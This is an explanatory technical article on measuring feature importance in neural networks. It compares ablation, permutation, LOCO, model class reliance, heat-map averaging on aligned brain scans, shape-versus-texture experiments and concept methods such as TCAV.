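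Shuffling gives the tag an importance of zero. After the shuffle, on average ten of the 20 tags land on cats, which the network then labels as dogs. These are mostly different cats from before, but there are just as many. Measured by errors, model reliance is 5 for the fur, because errors rise from 10% to 50%, and 1 for the tag. Fisher and colleagues describe a value of 1 as no reliance, in the sense that the loss doesn't change. That description would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether tags affect the labels, because a typical shuffle changes 16 labels, correcting eight and making eight wrong.

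The ranking by average change in score can even reverse between zeroing and shuffling. The fur ranks above the tag when each is zeroed (1 versus 0.8) but below it when each is shuffled (1 versus 1.28). Zeroing the tag affects only the 20 photographs that have one, but shuffling also adds tags to photographs that had none, and each added tag raises the score by 4.

All of these figures are correct, but they have different uses. Accuracy after zeroing a filter is the figure to use when deciding whether to delete it. The number of labels that change is the right measure for someone worried that a tag could change a label. Measuring accuracy after shuffling tests whether information about which animals wear the tags makes the network more accurate, and here it doesn't help at all.

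### Reliance and informativeness

All the figures in the table describe one trained network. Suppose someone trains new networks on the 100 photographs. Since the fur pattern alone separates the dogs from the cats, a new network can label every photograph correctly with or without the tag. Without the fur pattern, no rule gets more than 50% right. LOCO measured on these photographs is therefore 0 points for the tag and 50 points for the fur pattern.

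Reliance is how much one trained network depends on a feature, and ablation and shuffling are ways to measure it. Informativeness is how much a feature helps predict the correct label, whether or not any network uses it. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, similarly distinguish explaining a model, as an engineer does to debug it, from explaining the data, as a scientist does to learn about the world. Retraining is a way to explain the data. Fisher and colleagues object to using it to measure a model's reliance, because the result depends on two models and doesn't show how much either relies on the feature. They call the result "algorithm reliance", after the training procedure the two models share.

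Permutation importance can miss informative features and count uninformative ones as relevant. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows both errors in a simulation of 10,000 cases with five features, where the outcome depended on features 4 and 5. Feature 3 was also informative, because feature 4 was a noisy copy of it. Permutation importance missed feature 3, presumably because the trained models used feature 4 instead. Features 1 and 2 were nearly identical and had nothing to do with the outcome, but permutation importance counted both as relevant to a linear model. The model added 0.36 times feature 1 and subtracted 0.36 times feature 2. These terms cancelled out on unshuffled cases, but shuffling either feature stopped them from cancelling.

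How informative a feature is also depends on what else is known. Harel and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to predict cancer without data on smoking. Smokers chew more gum, and doctors tell people with earaches to chew gum. Earaches by themselves are useless for predicting cancer. But among people who chew gum, those without an earache are more likely to be smokers, so the earache becomes informative once the researcher knows who chews gum. LOCO measures what a feature adds to all the others. To measure how informative a feature is by itself, Ewald and colleagues suggest training a model on that feature alone and comparing it with the best constant guess.

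For the same reason, an informative feature isn't necessarily a cause. The researcher in this example might conclude that earaches protect against cancer.

### Two features that carry the same information

In the second set of photographs, where every dog and no cat wears a tag, the fur pattern and the tag always occur together. Zeroing either the fur filter or the tag filter alone leaves accuracy at 100%. Zeroing both leaves only the constant of −1, so the network labels everything "cat" and accuracy falls to 50%. Each filter therefore has an importance of zero, even though the network needs at least one of them to tell dogs from cats.

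Retraining doesn't help, because a new network can use whichever feature remains. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) makes this criticism of LOCO, which measures what each feature adds to the rest and so misses the value of the group. A version of LOCO removes features in groups, but someone has to guess which features belong together. Trying every group is impossible for a network with hundreds of filters. SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's performance over a dataset among its features, averages over the groups instead.

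Redundancy also means that equally good models can rely on different features. Harel and colleagues compare lasso and ridge regression, two standard ways of fitting a linear model, on data in which one feature appears twice. Lasso puts all the weight on one copy, while ridge splits it equally, so the two models have different importance scores even though their predictions are identical.

Two networks could likewise label the second set of photographs perfectly, one using only the fur pattern and the other only the tag. Shuffling the fur would cost the first network 50 points and the second nothing. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose reporting a range, which they call model class reliance:

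[ smallest MR(*f*), largest MR(*f*) ] over all models *f* with expected loss ≤ reference loss + ε

The reference loss is that of a benchmark model, and a model counts as good if its loss exceeds the benchmark's by at most ε. If we measure importance by differences in accuracy instead of ratios, the range for fur on the second set is 0 to 50 points. A high lower end would mean that every good model needs the feature, and a low upper end would mean that a good model can do without it with little loss of accuracy. With a range from 0 to 50, we can't tell from the photographs whether a network has to use fur, so the only way to find out about a particular network is to test it.

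Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the program, so they fit other models to its scores and concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors. They say computing the range for neural networks is still an open problem.

### Inputs the network never met

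Shuffling does detect both features in the second set. Shuffling the tags gives one to about half of the cats, and the network mislabels those cats. Shuffling the fur pattern has the same effect. Accuracy falls to 75% in each case, so each feature has an importance of 25 points. However, all the mistakes are on cats with a tag or the fur pattern, and the second set contains no such cats.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues that this makes shuffling seriously misleading. Its example is a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model has no training data on pregnant men, so its predictions for them depend on how its design extrapolates.

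Hooker and Mentch tested the argument on an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, and feature 9 had a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, random forests, small neural networks and linear models produced the same, correct ranking. After they gave features 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked these two above features 3 to 5, and often above feature 9. The linear models kept the correct ranking, because a linear model that has learned the right formula extrapolates correctly.

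*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that, in regression, a useless feature correlated with a useful one can have a non-zero permutation importance no matter how large the test set is.

Borgonovo and colleagues instead shuffle only the part of each feature that the other features can't predict. They convert each feature to a bell-curve scale before predicting it, and convert the result back after shuffling. They prove that the new data follow the same distribution as the old if a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on each other.

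They also fitted a linear regression with interactions to 506 records of house values in Boston, and it predicted well. Plain shuffling of one feature, labelled ZN, increased the squared error by about 220. This is more than twice the variance of the house values (about 84), so predicting the average every time would have given a smaller error. With restricted shuffling, the increase was only 0.72. With another restricted method from the same paper, it was 54, so the choice of restriction can matter almost as much as having one. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

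Borgonovo and colleagues also reused Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature test, but the two groups disagree about what importance should measure. Hooker and Mentch expect features 1 and 3 to tie because they have the same weight. For Borgonovo and colleagues, the correct importance of feature 1 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with feature 2 rises to 0.9, because feature 2 then carries most of the same information. Restricted shuffling measures the information that only the shuffled feature provides, which brings back the problem of redundancy. In the second set of photographs, the tag determines the fur pattern exactly, so restricted shuffling would change nothing and give both features zero importance.

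Impossible inputs make a score a poor guide to what the data contain. They are less of a problem if the score is meant to measure what the network relies on. A network trained on the second set of photographs may well be given a cat with a tag once it is in use, and it helps to know that it would label the cat "dog". Pregnant men are different because such inputs are unlikely to come up in use. In a convolutional network, shuffling a channel between images combines one picture's fur responses with another picture's outlines, and it is hard to say which of the two cases that resembles more. Restricting the shuffling to realistic combinations would require a model of how hundreds of channels depend on one another.

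### Estimating importance from several trained models

Training the same design twice, with different starting values or a different sample of the data, can produce two networks that are equally accurate but have different importance scores. One response is to train several models and average their scores. Another is to combine the models into an ensemble, which averages their predictions, and measure each feature's importance to the ensemble. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* and find that the ensemble usually gives better estimates, though how much better depends on the measure.

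For LOCO the gain is large. LOCO subtracts the loss of one trained model from that of another, and each has some extra loss because its training was imperfect. These two extra losses generally differ, so they distort the result. Averaging ten LOCO scores smooths out random variation but leaves the average distortion in place. An ensemble has less extra loss to begin with. For *B* models whose predictions have a correlation of ρ with one another, and with squared error as the loss, Paillard and colleagues derive

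error of the ensemble's score ≈ error of the averaged scores × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*B*)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut the error to 55%. The derivation assumes that the models' systematic errors are the same with and without the feature, so this factor is only a rough guide.

Permutation importance and its conditional version gain little from ensembling, because they compare the same model's loss before and after the change, and most of the extra loss cancels out. Integrated gradients gains nothing, because an ensemble's attributions are exactly the average of its members' attributions, since both the gradient and the sum along the path are linear.

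In experiments on three artificial datasets with 20 features each, the ensemble's LOCO and SAGE scores were closer to the true values and better at separating relevant features from irrelevant ones. Paillard and colleagues then predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study. An ensemble of ten models explained 62% of the variation, while the individual models explained 54% on average. LOCO on the ensemble identified two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass, while the averaged scores for them were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

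The "true" importance in this work is that of the best possible predictor, so the advice is about how informative features are. It doesn't apply to auditing one network, because an ensemble would mix in what other networks depend on, and nobody is using those networks. Paillard and colleagues also tested only tabular data. They left out images because a column in a table means the same thing in every row, whereas a pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next.

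## What counts as the same feature in different images

It makes sense to ask how much worse a model does without one blood protein, but it is much less clear what the same question would mean for one pixel of a photograph. The argument against asking it has four steps:

1. An importance score compares a network's performance over a dataset with and without a feature, so the feature must be recognisable in every input.
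2. A column of a table is recognisable in this way.
3. A pixel position in ordinary photographs is not, because objects move from picture to picture.
4. A pixel can therefore have an attribution, which concerns one photograph, but as a rule no meaningful importance.

A pixel position can have a measurable importance even if it doesn't correspond to a recognisable feature. For example, one can shuffle the pixel in row 50, column 80 among 10,000 photographs and record the drop in accuracy. This measures how much the network depends on whatever appears at that position, which is occasionally useful. If a picture agency stamped its name in the same corner of every photograph of a horse, the importance of that corner would reveal a shortcut. Taimeskhanov and colleagues disconnected the bottom strip of the image from the output of VGG16, so that strip had zero importance on any dataset, whatever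 the photographs showed there. However, people usually want to know the importance of the things in an image rather than the positions where they appear.

The claim about tables is the safest of the four. According to *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022), the dataset defines the features of a table, which is not true of images. But a column is consistent only if the people who fill it in record the same thing. If one hospital measures glucose before breakfast and another after lunch, the column contains two quantities under one heading.

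Handwritten digits usually sit in the middle of the frame, and passport photographs have the eyes at about the same height, but according to *Global explainability in aligned image modalities* (2021), collections of natural images are rarely aligned. Grouping pixels into larger units doesn't by itself match features across images. *REVEL* mentions grouping them into equal squares or into segments that a program finds in each image. A square still marks only a position in the frame, though a larger one. A segment follows the outline of an object, but the program numbers the segments of each image separately, so segment 7 in one image doesn't correspond to segment 7 in another.

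### Twenty tags at ten positions

Suppose the 20 tags in the 100 photographs appear at ten different positions, with two photographs for each position. Against the all-zero baseline, a tag contributes 4 to the score, and a heat map can show this as a 4 at the tag's position. In the average of all 100 heat maps, each of the ten positions gets

2 × 4 / 100 = 0.08

The tag filter's channel contributes 4 in 20 of the photographs, wherever the tag is, so its average is

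20 × 4 / 100 = 0.8

This is also the average change in the score when the tag filter is set to zero.

The ten positions still add up to 0.8, but the averaged map doesn't show which positions belong together. Suppose the fur pattern is always in the centre, away from the tags, and contributes 2 in each of 50 photographs, so the centre of the map averages 1. The centre then looks 12.5 times as strong as any position with a tag, although the two filters average 1 and 0.8. If all the tags were in one corner, that corner would average 0.8, ten times the tags' current peak, even though every score and label would stay the same.

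Removing a position instead of averaging attributions has the same problem. Suppose each position has one dog's tag and one cat's tag. Painting over one position in all 100 photographs corrects the network's label for one cat and raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. The position's importance is −1 point, compared with −10 points for the tag filter.

This happens because a convolutional network slides the same filter across the image instead of using a separate detector for a tag at each position. A tag 20 pixels further left produces the same response 20 positions further left in the channel, and pooling then discards the location. All 20 tags therefore affect the score through the same number, *b*. A network like VGG16 also applies the same early filters everywhere, though its later layers can treat a tag in the corner differently from one in the centre.

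### Brain scans aligned to a template

Medical images are the main exception. *Global explainability in aligned image modalities* points out that chest X-rays are naturally aligned, and that retinal images line up once all the right eyes are flipped. It proposes averaging heat maps pixel by pixel to find the regions a network generally uses. Brain researchers often go further and warp every scan to a standard template, such as MNI152, so that each voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) falls in roughly the same part of the brain in every person.

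In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained small three-dimensional convolutional networks on 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex. They warped the scans to the template and erased everything outside the brain, a routine step called skull-stripping. The networks' average accuracy was 81.6%. When they averaged the LRP heat maps of the test scans, they found most of the relevance along the edge of the brain.

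The average shows only where the relevance lies, so it doesn't establish that Alzheimer's disease attacks the brain's surface. The disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline carries information about the disease. But the outline also depends on where the skull-stripping program cut, and either effect could give the same voxels high relevance.

Tinauer and colleagues tested how much the tissue inside the outline mattered by reducing the scans to pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter, and training new networks on them. With skull-stripping, accuracy stayed between 78.1% and 81.6%. They conclude that the networks rely very little on grey-white texture. However, retraining shows only that a network can do almost as well without the texture, and the original network might still have been using it. The heat maps of the new networks correlated with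 those of the original at only 0.51 to 0.58, so these maps don't show that the networks worked in the same way.

LRP may also be partly responsible for the bright edge. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, tested attribution methods on about 45,000 brain scans, using tasks for which they knew where the relevant information was. For one task, they took the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, and subtracted the part they could predict from measurements of other regions. When they deleted the target region from the scans in such tasks, networks could no longer predict the remainder, so relevance outside the region was an error of the attribution method.

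LRP with its usual rules marked areas far outside the targets, and Grad-CAM often missed them altogether. Both faults also appeared in maps averaged across people, since averaging reduces only errors that vary from person to person. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a scan, located the targets much more reliably. Siegel and colleagues suspect that some LRP rules pull relevance towards high-contrast borders, such as the edge of a skull-stripped brain. The accuracy on black-and-white scans doesn't depend on any heat map, so it is better evidence that shape is enough for the task.

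Gradient times input also did well in their tests. *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* uses it to make average maps for networks that predict age and sex. However, Siegel and colleagues are wary of its baseline because a voxel value of zero represents something other than brain tissue. The method therefore compares a patient's brain with no brain rather than with a healthy one.

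Warping heat maps to a template can also hide something the network used. In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), from the same group in Graz, trained networks on unwarped scans that reflect iron levels in the brain and warped only the heat maps. They sorted the maps into clusters and averaged each cluster. For the network trained on skull-stripped scans, the clusters of unwarped maps highlighted different regions and seemed to reflect the brain's mask and volume. After warping, the clusters merged. A feature that depends on position in the original scan is easier to recognise before warping.

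Alignment doesn't help with damage that occurs in different places in different people, such as white-matter lesions. Averaging dilutes these lesions just as it dilutes the tags. Siegel and colleagues therefore compared each person's heat map with a map of that person's own lesions. They also caution that an accurate heat map doesn't necessarily show biology. A network may have learned to recognise differences between scanners, or it may use a healthy region as context for a change elsewhere.

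Named regions are less sensitive to small misalignments than voxels. Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, studied convolutional networks that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. A voxel map doesn't reveal which biological property the network responded to, so for 1,855 people they added up the relevance within each region of the person's own brain and correlated the totals with the region's volume or thickness. The strongest correlation, 0.69, was for the volume of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities. Part of this correlation may arise because a larger ventricle has more voxels to add up.

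*AdaptAD* (2026) corrects for size by dividing a region's share of the saliency by its share of the brain's volume, so a value of 1 means the region has as much saliency as its size alone would predict. The paper's main model is not a convolutional network, but the paper includes one for comparison. That network spread its saliency over the whole brain and gave every disease stage a probability of about 0.33, so its heat map had almost no decision to explain.

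### Positions and channels fixed by design

Some images have fixed positions because people constructed them that way. Chushig-Muzo, López-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *VG-TIE*, turn each row of a table into a 64-by-64 image for a convolutional network. Every column of the table has its own position, marked by a circle that is green if the value is above average and red if it is below. The circle grows with the distance from the average, and lines connect columns according to a rule that compares their values. The attribution for column *j* in one row is

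*φⱼ* = Grad-CAM value at the column's pixel × brightness of that pixel

and the column's "global importance" is the average of *φⱼ* over all rows.

This average always describes the same feature, unlike the average for a pixel in photographs, but it can still be a poor measure of importance. A value equal to its column's average leaves the pixel black, so the column gets a score of zero even if the prediction depended on the value being normal. If two columns land on the same pixel, the program moves one of them by one pixel, and Grad-CAM's grid is probably too coarse to separate them.

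On a dataset of 768 people, some with diabetes, glucose came first in all five of the paper's rankings, including those from two tree-based models. The number of pregnancies ranked high when Chushig-Muzo and colleagues compared the network's average attributions between the classes, but low in the tree-based models. The tree-based rankings can't be used to determine which ranking is right for the network, because the network may rely on different features. Removing the pregnancy column and measuring the network's accuracy would test this directly, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

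Pooling has the opposite effect here than in photographs, because position distinguishes one column from another. A network that pooled each channel over the whole image would lose most of the information about which column had the unusual value.

Sensor recordings have channels with fixed meanings, whatever the type of network. In *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, Papry, Spinnato and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer and an LSTM, a network for sequences. Each predicts whether a radio link in a mobile phone network will fail the next day, using four days of link and weather measurements. For each channel, they added up the SHAP values over time and averaged the totals over the correctly predicted failures. In the transformer's results for rural areas, two link measurements accounted for almost 86% of the total, and the weather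 for almost nothing.

They then trained a smaller transformer without the weather data. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, was 4% better in rural areas and 20% better in urban ones, so the task didn't require weather data, at least with this design. The average covers only correctly predicted failures, so it could miss a channel that mainly helps the model avoid false alarms.

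### Units that persist across photographs

For ordinary photographs, the easiest unit to track is a filter, because its weights are the same for every image. Ablation can remove it for every image at once. It is harder to know what the filter represents. A filter that people call a tag detector might also respond to number plates. If the network is retrained, the filter in the same place may detect something else.

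Named segments, such as "ear" or "grass", mean the same thing for any network, but a person or a program has to find and label them in every photograph, and labelling errors affect the scores. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) shows that the names matter because methods that sort heat maps by their spatial pattern would probably split a watermark into several clusters if it appeared in several places. Averaging attributions over named segments avoids this, but a score of 15 for a segment means little without other scores from the same method, network and dataset to compare it with.

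Concepts such as "striped" or "contains a chair" don't need outlines, and they can overlap. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) averages the attribution of "striped" over, for example, 200 images with zebras. Because a concept like "wheel" overlaps with "car", the scores for different concepts don't add up to the prediction. *DEPICT* (Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues, 2024) shuffles concepts among image captions and generates new images from the captions. It makes three testable assumptions: that the relevant concepts can be shuffled in the captions, that the network classifies the generated images about as well as real ones, and that changing one concept doesn't change the others.

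Properties such as contrast, brightness and texture can belong to an entire image. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a study of how people use heat maps, points out that heat maps usually don't highlight such properties, because they have no particular location. Measuring the importance of one means altering it throughout each image. The result is meaningful only if the alteration preserves everything else, including shapes, and doesn't make the images so strange that the network fails for that reason alone.

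## Measuring the importance of textures, concepts and motifs

A texture can cover an entire photograph, a concept such as stripes can appear in any part of it, and a motif (a short pattern of letters that recurs in DNA or RNA) can occur anywhere along a strand. People can recognise each of these in many inputs, which isn't true of a single pixel position in ordinary photographs. To measure the importance of one, researchers change it in many inputs and record how the network's output changes, but it is hard to do this without changing anything else in the input.

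### Texture and shape in conflict

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. The usual account was that networks assemble edges into parts and parts into objects, and so rely on shape. But in earlier experiments, networks could still classify photographs after researchers had destroyed the overall shape and kept the texture, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture. In the 2018 study, human volunteers and four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) sorted the same images into 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant and bottle.

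Geirhos and colleagues first removed the texture from photographs by filling the objects in black or reducing the images to edges. The networks recognised far fewer of these images than people did, which suggested that the networks needed texture. But a network trained only on photographs may also fail on line drawings because they look unlike its training data, so the researchers didn't treat this result as decisive.

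Instead, they made images in which shape and texture conflicted. They used a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave this cat a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant. The full test had 1,280 such images, made from pictures of objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly, so a network that called the cat an elephant could recognise the same cat in its normal fur.

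The result for each network is

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape share of 95.9%. AlexNet had 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The shape share excludes answers that matched neither cue, and both people and networks gave many of these.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape share of 81%. The preference for texture therefore depends on the training data and isn't built into the network's design.

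The repainted images also helped to show how informative each cue is. One network in the study could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so fine local detail is informative about ImageNet classes. When trained and tested on the repainted images, it reached only 10.0%. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training, so shape is informative too. When both cues are informative, the data don't determine which one a network relies on.

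### Preference and reliance

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflict test also fails to show how much a network relies on a cue. The test measures which cue the network follows when two cues disagree, whereas reliance is how much worse the network performs when one of them is removed.

Conflict images and importance scores give different answers for the two-filter network. A cat with a tag is a conflict image, because the missing fur pattern indicates "cat" and the tag indicates "dog". The network classifies all ten of these cats as dogs. On the 100 photographs, though, the fur filter has an importance of 40 points and the tag filter −10. The tag determines the result on the conflict images because it has the larger weight, but the fur filter is more important across the photographs because most of the dogs have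 only the fur pattern to identify them.

A network might have a preference for texture over shape without relying heavily on texture. In an ordinary photograph of an elephant, the skin and the outline both indicate an elephant. The network might classify by the skin whenever the two indicate different classes, yet still recognise most elephants by their outline when the skin is blurred.

Burgert and colleagues also object to the conflict images. The texture images contained colour and pieces of shape as well as texture. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many copies of the object, so their "bottle" texture consisted of bottles. The texture also filled the background, so it covered more of the image than the object's shape did. The volunteers answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape, though this is unlikely to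 explain a share as high as 95.9%.

### Suppressing one property at a time

Burgert and colleagues returned to removing cues. They took 800 images, 50 from each of 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each. They cut the image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. Shuffling a six-by-six grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

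Twenty people took part. Each saw any given image in only one of its five versions, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose a category from a list of names or clicked "not clear". The networks classified the same images. The measure is the accuracy on the altered images divided by the accuracy on the originals, so 100% means the alteration did not lower accuracy.

| Accuracy kept (%) | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
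|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP (a transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 83% with disrupted global shape, but only 28% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. A ResNet-50 with the same design but modern training kept 62% with disrupted local shape, so the difference must come from training. Modern training doesn't always help, though. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24%, while the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%.

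The standard ResNet-50 can recognise most of the objects when their texture is smoothed, but usually can't recognise them from shuffled pieces. Both findings are compatible with its tendency to choose the elephant over the cat in the conflict test. The title of the 2025 paper denies a bias, but the experiment measures reliance. The same table supports part of the older claim, because the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, while people lost only 2%.

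Comparing the columns of the table is risky because the alterations aren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues checked this with two measures of fine detail and two measures of edges. At almost the experiment's setting, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Comparing networks within one column is safer because every network was tested on the same images.

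Shuffling also creates images unlike anything the networks saw in training, the same problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to give up on silhouettes. The cuts leave a grid of false edges. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied these edges from the shuffled images onto the intact ones. With an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the edges alone and 7% with shuffling, so the edges may account for about half of the loss. With a four-by-four grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. The edges affected ConvNeXtV2 less. With the eight-by-eight grid, it scored 91% with the edges alone and 35% with shuffling. The false edges also interrupt some real outlines, so this control can't completely separate the effect of added edges from the effect of disrupted shape. Still, not all of the standard ResNet-50's 28% should be counted as reliance on local shape.

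The choice of test images could also matter. Most were images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. In such images, texture, shape and colour probably all indicate the same class, so a network can lose one and still classify the image correctly. As in the second set of dog and cat photographs, this redundancy would make reliance on each feature look smaller than it is on ordinary photographs.

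A separate analysis on all 1,000 ImageNet classes fits this explanation. A ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. The drop from 80% to 62% for texture may also reflect the harder task, since distinguishing 1,000 classes takes finer detail than distinguishing cats from elephants. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88.0% of the classes. Exceptions included corn, zebra and stone wall, for which the model kept an unusually large part of its accuracy after shuffling.

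The scoring rule has a smaller effect. In the main experiment, an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the category a probability above 50%. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape instead of 28%, and local shape was still the most important of the four properties.

The ranking changes with the kind of image, even for networks of the same design. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on satellite and aerial images and on medical images. Reducing texture did much more damage on the satellite and aerial images, where classes such as fields and residential areas look like textures. Removing colour did the most damage on most of the medical datasets, which include stained tissue and photographs of skin.

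### Concepts as directions inside a network

Greyscale conversion removes colour from any photograph, but no filter removes "striped" or "has a wheel". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, look for the concept inside the network instead. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), gives one number for a concept and a class:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. Some of the concepts in the paper needed only 30 images.
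2. Run both sets through the network and record all the responses in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of responses apart. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept's direction.
4. For each image of the class, such as each zebra, compute how fast the class score changes when the layer's responses move slightly in that direction.
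5. Report the fraction of the class's images for which the score rises.

Write *Aⱼ* for the responses in the layer, *vⱼ* for the parts of the concept's direction, and *S* for the class score. The sensitivity of image *x* to the concept is

*s*(*x*) = Σ over *j* of *vⱼ* · ∂*S*/∂*Aⱼ*

and the TCAV score is

(number of images in the class with *s*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

Even a random set of images produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and reject a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. Concepts that passed included "striped" for zebras, "red" for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds.

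The TCAV score covers a whole class, but it counts only the signs of local sensitivities, as Kim and colleagues note. In the two-filter network, let the layer's responses be *a* and *b*, which can each vary between 0 and 1. The sensitivities are then 2 for the fur and 4 for the tag in every photograph, so both concepts have a TCAV score of 1 for dogs. The tag's score would still be 1 if its weight were 0.01, and the 40 dogs without tags count towards that score as much as the ten with tags.

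Real networks have the same problem in their last layer before the class scores. Each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's responses, so a concept's sensitivity is the same for every image and its TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. In earlier layers, the TCAV score can be high even when the average sensitivity is negative, because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their sizes. For example, if the sensitivity to stripes is 0.01 for 90 zebra images and −5 for another ten, the TCAV score is 0.9, which suggests that stripes support the class, but the average sensitivity is about −0.49. The significance test doesn't prevent this because a tiny effect with a consistent sign passes it.

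One advantage of ignoring the size of the sensitivities is that an image still counts in full when a feature's effect is saturated, because the sensitivity is then small but still positive. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could include size, but it would lose this advantage.

A concept's direction also depends on what its example images have in common, which may not be the concept they are labeled with. Kim and colleagues built a "CEO" direction and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because the example photographs showed people in suits. A high TCAV score for "CEO" could therefore mean that the network is sensitive to pinstripes.

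### Disturbing a whole class at once

In *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, Wu, Su and colleagues mainly object that a derivative describes the network only near one image, and that combining many derivatives doesn't change this. They add that analysing each zebra image separately misses what the network treats as common to zebras.

Their method looks for a single pattern *δ*, the same size as the images, that makes the network stop recognising the class when subtracted from the class's images. The pattern should be as small as possible, and it should still work after slight rotation or added noise. A computer finds it by gradual adjustment, much as an attacker would search for an adversarial image. The importance of unit *j* is then its average drop in response over the *N* images, with negative values set to zero:

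*Iⱼ* = max(0, (1/*N*) Σ over *n* of [ *Aⱼ*(*xₙ*) − *Aⱼ*(*xₙ* − *δ*) ])

A second step turns these numbers into scores for concepts. It adds up the channels of each layer, weighted by their importance, and measures how well the combined response separates images of a concept from other images. If the response separates striped images well, "striped" gets a high score for the class.

For the two-filter network, a pattern that turns all 50 dogs into cats has to reduce both filters' responses to 0, because a tagged dog keeps the label "dog" if it loses only its fur pattern or only its tag. The fur response falls from 1 to 0 in every dog, so its importance is 1. The tag response falls in only ten of the 50, so its importance is 0.2. Unlike TCAV, the method therefore accounts for how often dogs have each feature. But this first step measures changes in the responses and not their effect on the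 score, so the tag's importance doesn't reflect that its weight is twice that of the fur pattern.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 100 ImageNet classes. Subtracting the patterns cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 87.7% to 9.7%, with similar drops for GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They then trained small networks to recognise each class from the combined channels alone. For ResNet-50, these networks reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with 89.0% when averaged gradients determined the weights. This is evidence that the chosen channels are informative about the class, but it doesn't show that ResNet-50 relies on them, because the small networks learned their own way of using the responses. The comparison also doesn't test TCAV's score, because averaging gradients keeps their sizes, which TCAV discards.

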